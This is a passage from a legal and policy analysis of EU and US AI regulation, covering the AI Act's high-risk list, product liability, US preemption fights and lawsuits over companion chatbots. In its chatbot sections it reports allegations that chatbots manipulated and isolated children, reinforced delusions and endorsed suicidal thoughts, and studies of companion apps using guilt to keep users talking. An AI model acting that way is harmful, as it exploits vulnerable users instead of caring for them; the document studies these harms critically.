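The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour.

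Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, as makers of decision-support software do in the United States. But EU providers must document their reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can therefore find out who has claimed the exemption and ask why, whereas the FDA has no such list.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider also cannot make a listed use low-risk just by requiring a person to approve each result. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. This seems wise, given how often clinicians followed the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. It also differs from American medical software, where the argument from human review matters a great deal. The guidelines treat linked components, including AI agents working together, as one system if together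 they influence a listed decision. Otherwise a company could exempt a hiring tool by splitting it into "procedural" pieces.

Classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, which is a weakness for general chatbots. A teacher might use one to mark exams, which its developer may never have intended. The act treats anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose as its provider, so a school could owe testing and documentation duties that it cannot realistically perform.

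### How a use joins or leaves the list

The Commission can amend Annex III by a delegated act, which is much quicker than new legislation and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 7, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider eleven criteria when it compares the risks.

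A maths tutor that children use at home shows how these criteria work. Education is one of Annex III's eight areas, but within it the annex covers only admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes, decisions about what level of education someone should receive, and the detection of cheating. The home tutor plays no part in any institution's decisions, so adding it would require an amendment. The answers below are one reasonable application of the criteria.

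| Article 7 criterion | Home maths tutor | Reason to add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Private practice | No |
| Extent of use | Potentially millions of children | Yes |
| Data used | Years of mistakes, perhaps signs of a learning disability | Yes |
| Autonomy and human override | Chooses exercises alone, but a parent can intervene | Weak |
| Harm or serious concern so far | No incidents in the Commission's review | No |
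| Possible extent of harm | Poor teaching for many, rarely severe for one child | Weak |
| Dependence on the result | Families can stop using it | No |
| Vulnerability of those affected | Users are children | Yes |
| Ease of reversing the result | A wrong answer is easy to correct, a lost school year is not | Weak |
| Benefits | Cheap individual teaching | No |
| Protection under other EU law | Some, from consumer and data protection law | No |

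The European Commission considered "self-taught" learning systems in its May 2026 report, after a member state raised concerns about personalised learning. It concluded that in most cases they did not pose a risk equivalent to the uses listed in the EU's AI Act, because it had found little evidence of serious harm and no incidents. The act doesn't assign weights to its criteria for assessing risk, so someone who cared most about children's vulnerability could reach a different conclusion.

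The conclusion is probably right, but the lack of incidents is weak support for it. The Commission relied mainly on an OECD monitor that collects incidents largely from media coverage, and journalists seldom report that students have learned less than expected. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students with access to a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without it. When the researchers took the chatbot away, the same students scored 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The models were from 2023, but a controlled trial could reveal a harm that a database of news stories would miss.

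If the developer sells the same tutor to schools to mark work and choose what each pupil studies next, the tutor becomes high-risk without any amendment to the Act, because it now evaluates learning outcomes within an institution. The Article 6(3) exemption would probably not apply, since a system that evaluates each pupil's abilities is likely to be profiling them. The AI Act is better designed in this respect than the EU's old law on genetically modified organisms, because it classifies the tutor by what is at stake for the pupil, whereas the old law classified plants by laboratory technique.

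Two of the criteria sort risks less well. The Commission must consider whether an outcome is easy to reverse, but under Article 7 no outcome harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. Those are the only harms the article covers, so this criterion can hardly distinguish a brief loss of access to a service from a death. The Commission must also consider whether existing EU law offers effective remedies, "with the exclusion of claims for damages", so it can't count a good right to compensation as a reason to leave a use off the list. This exclusion can be defended, since many of the listed uses threaten rights that money restores poorly. But in Shavell's model, the strength of liability is one of the main things a regulator should consider before adding a rule.

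The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. Removing a rule that does any good would arguably fail the second condition. The Commission does consider the benefits of the technology, but the cost of a rule that achieves little is not a separate ground for removal.

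### The annual reviews

The AI Act requires regular checks on whether the reasons for its exclusions still hold, which Congress never required when it excluded derivatives. Under the review clause, on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess the list of high-risk uses and the list of bans once a year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether to add new areas to Annex III. Adding areas and changing the bans both require legislation, so the Commission can't do either by delegated act.

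The first annual report appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the act entered into force. The Commission had consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies and others, and analysed 3,791 incidents that the OECD monitor recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents were outside the act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU law. About 30% deserved closer study, and roughly two thirds of those concerned practices that the EU had banned or might consider banning.

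Most of the resulting advice was to keep watching. The Commission flagged scams, political disinformation, debt collection software and AI companions, among other things, but set no threshold for acting on any of them. It did identify one clear gap in the existing bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of real people without their consent.

Legislators closed this gap within weeks, in an amending law that was already under negotiation. The report probably influenced them less than events after May 2025, when its sample of incidents ended. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people in enormous numbers. Still, the act went from placing almost no duties on this use to banning it outright in about two years, while Congress took 22 years to make its first substantial cut to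 Section 230.

### What the digital omnibus changed

That amending law was the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026. It mostly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Duties for the uses in Annex III, due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

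Companies had a fair complaint about the old dates. The act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows official technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Several national governments had also been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules.

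The omnibus made some permanent changes as well:

- AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Previously they had to ensure, to their best extent, that it was sufficient.
- New bans cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without consent. They apply to a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

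The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real, that the act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time. She is right that the high-risk list is almost unchanged, but the delay matters because for 16 months it leaves recruitment software and credit scoring without the duties the EU designed for them. This temporary restraint isn't based on sorting risks, since nobody has found that these uses are safer than legislators thought in 2024.

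The delay may also have some permanent effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, though those used by public authorities must eventually comply. The delay may affect the list of high-risk uses in Annex III too. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the power to amend the list, which suggests that the Commission can review it now but can't yet add to it.

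### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive will soon be the main European remedy for physical injuries from AI in the lowest tier. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

Claimants gain a good deal under the new law, which counts software as a product, including AI used over the internet. The old law left this in doubt. Compensation covers physical injury, damage to personal property, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after sale from its own updates, or from what the system learns while under the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue an importer or representative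 inside it.

The directive also eases the burden of proving what went wrong inside a complicated system. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

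A court also presumes that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This presumption is less useful to people harmed by AI in the lowest tier, because the AI Act imposes many such requirements on high-risk systems and almost none on the rest. These people must usually prove the defect another way, although product liability is supposed to be the main safeguard for that tier. The omnibus has the same side effect for high-risk systems until December 2027, because their requirements don't apply until then.

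The directive leaves out several kinds of loss altogether.

| Loss | Covered by the revised directive? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or medically recognised psychological injury | Yes | National negligence law |
| Damage to personal property or private data | Yes | National negligence law |
| Discrimination | No | Discrimination law |
| Violation of privacy | No | Data protection law, which allows damages |
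| Purely financial loss | No | Contract, or national law where it allows such claims |
| Damage to property used only for business | No | Contract or national negligence law |

Suppose the home tutor suggests a chemistry experiment that releases a poisonous gas and injures a child. The family would have a claim if they could show a defect. They would have no claim under the directive if the tutor taught badly and the child failed an entrance exam.

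Even the chemistry case is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive keeps the distinction between products and information, so an AI company might argue that the tutor's answer was just bad advice. The family would reply that software is now a product and that this software's design made dangerous answers likely. The family has the better argument, since a chatbot's function is to produce answers, but no court has decided the question under the new law.

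The directive doesn't require AI companies to carry insurance, so a victim may win a claim against a small company and collect little. Most countries also let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence may matter more for AI than for most products, because developers often can't predict what a model will do.

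### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered harms outside product liability, such as discrimination, if national law compensated them. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, such as a breach of a legal duty, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. Claimants would not have had to show, for example, how a configuration error led to a rejected application.

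The proposal would have given less help to people harmed by AI in the lowest tier. The right to obtain evidence would have covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, a court could have presumed causation only if it considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

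A rejected job applicant who suspects that an algorithm was biased now depends mostly on older law. European discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose any information could count against the employer.

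Data protection law can help if a decision was fully automated. In February 2025 the same court ruled that an Austrian woman, refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive has therefore left Europeans with rights that differ by country and type of harm. These rights are better than no remedy, but they are a poor basis for assuming that courts will deal with whatever the AI Act leaves out.

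### The American moratorium

The United States has no general law that sorts AI by risk. Federal agencies such as the FDA regulate AI within their own fields, and states have passed laws on particular uses and a few on the most capable models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include almost any software whose score or recommendation influences a human decision. The bill did not separate these systems by risk, so it would have protected a tool for rejecting tenants as much as a spam filter.

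Under the House text, states could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that carried criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology. A ban on housing discrimination would have survived, but a duty to test tenant-screening AI for bias before using it probably would not have.

Senators first tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. It added exceptions for state laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Legal disputes over that phrase could have lasted most of the five years. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the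 moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had clearly lost.

### The executive order and the proposals of 2026

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Because an executive order can't by itself override state law, this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. Under the order, states with burdensome laws could lose some broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.

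A 2023 Supreme Court ruling is an obstacle for the lawsuits, because one of the order's main theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. The Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere, and it rejected the idea that effects in other states are enough to make a state law invalid.

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. The White House recommended that Congress override state laws that unduly burden AI and that it stop states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and control over their own use of AI. The White House did not want a new federal agency for AI. A discussion draft that Blackburn released the same month combined some preemption with new federal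 rights to sue AI developers over defective products. Congress has not passed either proposal.

### Blocking rules and blocking lawsuits

A preemption law can remove a state's power to impose duties in advance, a victim's power to sue, or both. Removing only the state's power keeps states from regulating in advance, while removing the victim's power to sue creates a kind of immunity. The House moratorium mainly targeted advance rules, but it was unclear how far it would have affected lawsuits.

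The House moratorium's exceptions covered a civil liability rule only if the rule applied generally and treated comparable technology alike. An ordinary negligence claim would probably have met that test, but a new statute making AI developers strictly liable for certain injuries would not have. The wording also left room for dispute over whether the moratorium blocked ordinary injury lawsuits. It blocked any state "law or regulation", and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that similar words in a boat safety statute did not block such lawsuits. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* the Court held that a state "requirement" normally includes the duties that courts enforce in these lawsuits, and the House text also used that word.

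The White House proposal went further in one respect, because it would stop states from penalising AI developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. The effect is limited if "penalise" means only fines, but if it includes damages, a developer that ignored repeated warnings about a customer's fraud might owe the victims nothing, much like platforms after *Zeran*. Congress could avoid this problem by adding one sentence stating that the law does not limit claims for damages under general state law.

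### The case for one light national regime

Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, proposed a moratorium in 2024 as a "learning period" in which officials could study AI before regulating it. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Thierer argues that differing state rules would hurt small companies most, because they can't afford lawyers in every state. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues similarly and adds that existing laws already cover many of the harms people fear from AI.

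Most state AI bills never pass, so their number overstates the problem. States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, many of them narrow. But one large state can still in effect set the rules for the whole country, because an AI model is usually the same product everywhere. California's legislators answer to less than an eighth of Americans, so if their rule delays a useful product, most of the people harmed can't vote against them.

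Thierer cites two precedents. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, which it renewed repeatedly and made permanent in 2016. In 2004 it created a learning period for commercial human spaceflight, during which the Federal Aviation Administration may not write most rules to protect passengers. Congress has extended this period several times, currently until 2028.

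Spaceflight is a good precedent for restraint, but it is much more selective than the House moratorium. The agency still licenses launches to protect people on the ground, who never agreed to the risk. Passengers must receive a written warning of the dangers before they consent. The agency can also restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board or contributed to a dangerous near miss.

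### The case against preemption without a replacement

In May 2025, forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House moratorium, which would have removed the states' rules without replacing them. Carson, with Section 230 in mind, warns against this. The EU's AI Act also restricts national governments, but it gives them a common set of rules.

The learning argument also counts against a moratorium, because if the 50 states can't try different rules, nobody finds out which ones reduce harm or how much they cost. A uniform rule is more useful once legislators know roughly what it should be, which they don't for most uses of AI. Where differences between state laws are expensive, Congress could override only the conflicting requirements, such as incompatible formats for the same disclosure.

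General law would still apply under preemption, as supporters can point out, and it would be enough for many minor risks, such as a bad translation app or a shopping assistant that picks the wrong shoes. But the House moratorium covered every use of AI and had no equivalent of the spaceflight exception for serious injuries. If a state had discovered in 2027 that an AI product was injuring children, it could have prosecuted crimes and enforced its general laws, but it could not have required a safer design until 2035.

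## Companion chatbots: from lawsuits to specific rules

Some American parents have blamed companion chatbots for their children's deaths. No state had specific rules for these products until November 2025, when a New York law took effect, so families relied on ordinary injury law. The House moratorium, had it been enacted, would probably have blocked the New York law.

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and continues the relationship from one conversation to the next. Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, offers millions of characters that other users created. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can play the same role for someone who treats it as a companion, and many of the later lawsuits concern ChatGPT.

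Parents allege that chatbots manipulated and isolated their children and exposed them to sexual content. Adult users and their relatives allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) discuss at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors, seven of whom had died by suicide. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen's (2026) review of court records, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026.

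### From the first deaths to the first rules

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports a man's suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai |
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old Character.AI user dies in Colorado; her parents sue in September 2025 |
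| February 2024 | Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, a Character.AI user, dies in Florida |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies, its founders and Google |
| 9 May 2025 | New York enacts a companion chatbot law |
| 20 May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies |
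| 13 October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 |
| 5 November 2025 | New York's law takes effect |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| 7 January 2026 | Garcia and the defendants announce a settlement in principle |
| February 2026 | A California court coordinates 12 cases against OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Washington and Oregon enact chatbot laws |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| 12 October 2026 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy |
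| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

The first substantive ruling came nearly 15 months after the death of Garcia's son, and the first specific rule took effect after 20 months. Counting from the Belgian report, the delays were almost 26 months and 31 months. New York enacted its law 11 days before the Garcia ruling, so legislators recognized that chatbots could be dangerous without relying on that ruling.

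Two of the early government steps were also fairly limited. Italy's order relied on data protection law and applied only in Italy. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

Judge Anne Conway had to decide only whether Garcia's claims could succeed if her allegations were true. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case. She let the other claims, including product liability and wrongful death, proceed to the exchange of evidence.

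Strict product liability applies only to products, and the defendants argued that an app is not one. Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia complained of defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not so far as she complained of the ideas expressed in it. A federal appeals court drew a similar distinction in a 1991 case about a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers became severely ill. It held that the book's contents were not a product, although a badly bound copy might have been.

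A chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words, because the company's design choices produce those words. If a chatbot never breaks character when a child describes being in danger, one can call that a design defect or a series of badly chosen sentences. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, not a product. If courts agree, families can still sue for negligence, which is usually harder to prove.

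### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. It had precedents, including a 1988 case in which a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, largely on free speech grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the company also said its users have a right to receive speech, so it might not matter who the speaker is.

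Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong.

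*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a serious argument on her side, based on a test that the scholars Austin and Levy call "speech certainty". Under this test, words are someone's speech only if that person knows what they are saying. Engineers who train a language model don't know what it will tell a given user. But the test seems too narrow, since a reader can have an interest in a useful answer even if nobody composed it.

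The critics are probably right that much chatbot output deserves some free speech protection, if only for the sake of its readers. But that wouldn't settle these cases, because the law sometimes punishes people for their words too. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence. Requiring companies to check users' ages also raises fewer speech problems than requiring their chatbots to avoid certain sentences.

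No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling, because the parties settled. The settlement's terms are not on the docket, and Garcia's case ended on 15 October 2026 without a decision on the full evidence. Defendants still use the speech defence in other cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University disputes OpenAI's use of it. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Goldman, the law professor who defends Section 230, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings for plaintiffs might give them false hope.

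### Proving what caused a suicide

Causation may be harder for families than either of those questions. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's negligence and the death. Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does, or brought on the mental state that led to the death. A company's conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but in California it generally has to be a substantial factor.

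*Raine v. OpenAI* shows what both sides will argue. The parents say their son's death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had shown risk factors for several years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The defence is legitimate but incomplete, because a chatbot could recommend a helpline and still make matters worse in the rest of the conversation. A long history of suicidal thoughts could also make a user more vulnerable to a badly designed product.

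A chat log gives families an unusual advantage because it records what the program told the user and when. Nobody has to guess which company was involved, as they might if the harm were a cancer. But families can't use the log to show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Statistics don't help much with an individual death either. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, and Hilbert puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. At that rate, roughly 1,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A rise in deaths among users could therefore reflect only a rise in the number of users, and an effect large enough to matter could go undetected in the total.

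The California cases have not reached these questions. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' request for coordination involve deaths, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

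In a separate federal case, relatives allege that ChatGPT played a part in a man killing his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge decided in April 2026 only that the case need not wait for related state proceedings. If the allegations are true, the mother, like Naibel Benavides Leon in the Florida car crash, died because of a product that someone else was using.

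State governments can avoid some of the difficulty by suing over deceptive marketing, since they generally don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits of October 2026 mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. With Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts will consider similar claims. The courts might disagree, but their rulings would at least create the precedents that Section 230 prevented for social media.

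### What the companies changed

The companies didn't wait for a verdict before changing their products.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis messages, a stricter model for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | Garcia's lawsuit, the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls | A lawsuit by two Texas families |
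| August 2025 | Meta tells its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | A Reuters report on its internal guidelines, and a senator's inquiry |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raine lawsuit, the FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops under-18s from having open-ended chats | More lawsuits, the FTC inquiry, SB 243 and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |

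The timing strongly suggests that outside pressure mattered, but it doesn't show whether companies were reacting to the fear of damages or to bad publicity. Meta's change followed a news story rather than a lawsuit over a death. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Lawsuits had prompted many of those reports and questions, so they contributed to the ban even if no executive was thinking about damages.

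Garcia (2025) also presented her case as evidence to legislators, citing her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss it and the judge's order in written testimony for a Senate hearing in September 2025. The following month two senators had a bill before Congress that would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

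Character Technologies then ran short of money and filed for bankruptcy. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", so lawsuits were one cause among several. The company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property.

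The families who had already sued were relatively fortunate. A referee approved individual payments under their group settlement on 11 October, one day before the company filed for bankruptcy. Someone who discovers an injury later may have to compete with the company's other creditors. Google was also a defendant, which could have made a settlement easier to fund, but it denied making or distributing the app. Most start-ups would not have a co-defendant like Google. A developer in this market could realistically be unable to pay damages, and none of the four state laws in this section requires companion chatbot companies to carry insurance.

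### Distress, dependence and benefit

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. The survey counted general assistants as companions if teenagers used them for personal conversation. It measured only exposure, and most of these teenagers probably came to no harm.

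In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (the groups may overlap). Hilbert multiplies the first figure by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.35 million for each of the other two groups. OpenAI's classifiers can make mistakes, and the figures don't measure how many people became distressed because of ChatGPT, but they are still a good reason to care how it responds.

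The best experiment on dependence doesn't settle that question. Cathy Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks in 2025. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but these assignments made little consistent difference. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, but lonely people may use chatbots more. The experiment also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

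The evidence that some companies design for attachment is somewhat clearer. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the responses used tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. In experiments with adults, these tactics kept people talking longer, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

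De Freitas also produced some of the best evidence of benefit. In another set of experiments, his team found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said, without being asked, that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. That is encouraging, but the students were existing users, and people whom Replika had harmed may have been less likely to take part.

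A chatbot built for treatment has stronger results. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to four weeks of treatment with a program called Therabot or to a waiting list. Eight weeks after the start, symptoms among Therabot users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. But clinicians had helped write Therabot's training material and staff monitored the conversations, safeguards that an entertainment app for teenagers doesn't have by default.

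None of these studies randomly assigned children to use a companion app for months, so there is no good estimate of the apps' average effect on children. An average could also hide severe harm to a few. The evidence is strong enough to justify requiring basic protection for children in crisis, but it doesn't show that companion chatbots are bad for most users.

### What the new laws require

New York requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer the user to crisis services and regularly tell users that the companion is an AI (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)). The state attorney general enforces the law.

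California's SB 243 imposes similar duties and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. An earlier version would also have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might keep minors from using these tools at all.

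Injured people can sue under SB 243 for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* notes that the law's duties add to a company's other legal obligations instead of replacing them. This arrangement is better than Section 230. A specific duty also gives judges a more definite standard than reasonable care, at least for harm after the law took effect.

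Washington's and Oregon's laws regulate more of the product's design, as Gluck (2026) observes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and a procedure for responding to signs of eating disorders. Oregon requires companies to prevent their chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. These rules address the harms that parents describe more directly, but a ban on romantic conversation regulates what a chatbot may say, so it invites the First Amendment challenge that Conway left open.

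Legislators have also struggled to define a companion chatbot. Washington excludes general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Yet its law covers chatbots that sustain a relationship across conversations, and IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* warns that this could include a shop's customer service bot. Courts could read the exclusion broadly enough to exempt the kind of product involved in the Raine case, or narrowly enough to burden businesses that pose almost no such risk. It would make more sense to apply the crisis duties to any chatbot that holds open-ended personal conversations with the public, and to apply the rules on romance and dependence only when the user is a minor.

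Nobody yet knows whether these laws reduce harm. From July 2027, companies must report to California how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures, according to ZwillGen. A rise in referrals could mean better detection, more users or more distress. The Raine case is another reason for doubt, because OpenAI says ChatGPT had already done many times what the new laws mainly require. Independent tests of whole conversations, especially long ones, would be more informative than counting referrals.

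### Did the lawsuits work?

People who favour leaving new technology to the courts can point to how much changed without a verdict. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats 13 months after Garcia sued, a stricter limit than New York or California requires. Two states had written specific rules within 20 months of her son's death. Relying on lawsuits also left companies free to build products like Therabot in the meantime.

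Critics can reply that children died before this process began. Compensation can't reverse those deaths, and the main defendant in the early cases went bankrupt. The danger to minors was also foreseeable. Italy's regulator had objected to Replika's lack of age checks nine months before the Colorado girl died and a year before Garcia's son did. By then search engines had displayed crisis helplines for more than a decade, so meeting a basic duty to respond to a suicidal child would have required little new technology or money.

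For minors, the critics have the better case. Sunstein's narrower principle applies most clearly here because the harm was irreversible and a modest precaution would have imposed little burden. By early 2023 a legislature could reasonably have required age checks and a tested response to signs that a user was suicidal, and banned sexual role play with children. It's uncertain whether those rules would have saved any of the children in these cases.

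Delaying rules about adults' emotional dependence is easier to defend. Many adults choose these products knowingly, some clearly benefit, and researchers still can't say which features cause lasting harm. But three of the five deaths described in the California coordination request were of adults, so a crisis duty limited to minors would be hard to justify.

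## Catastrophic harm from frontier models

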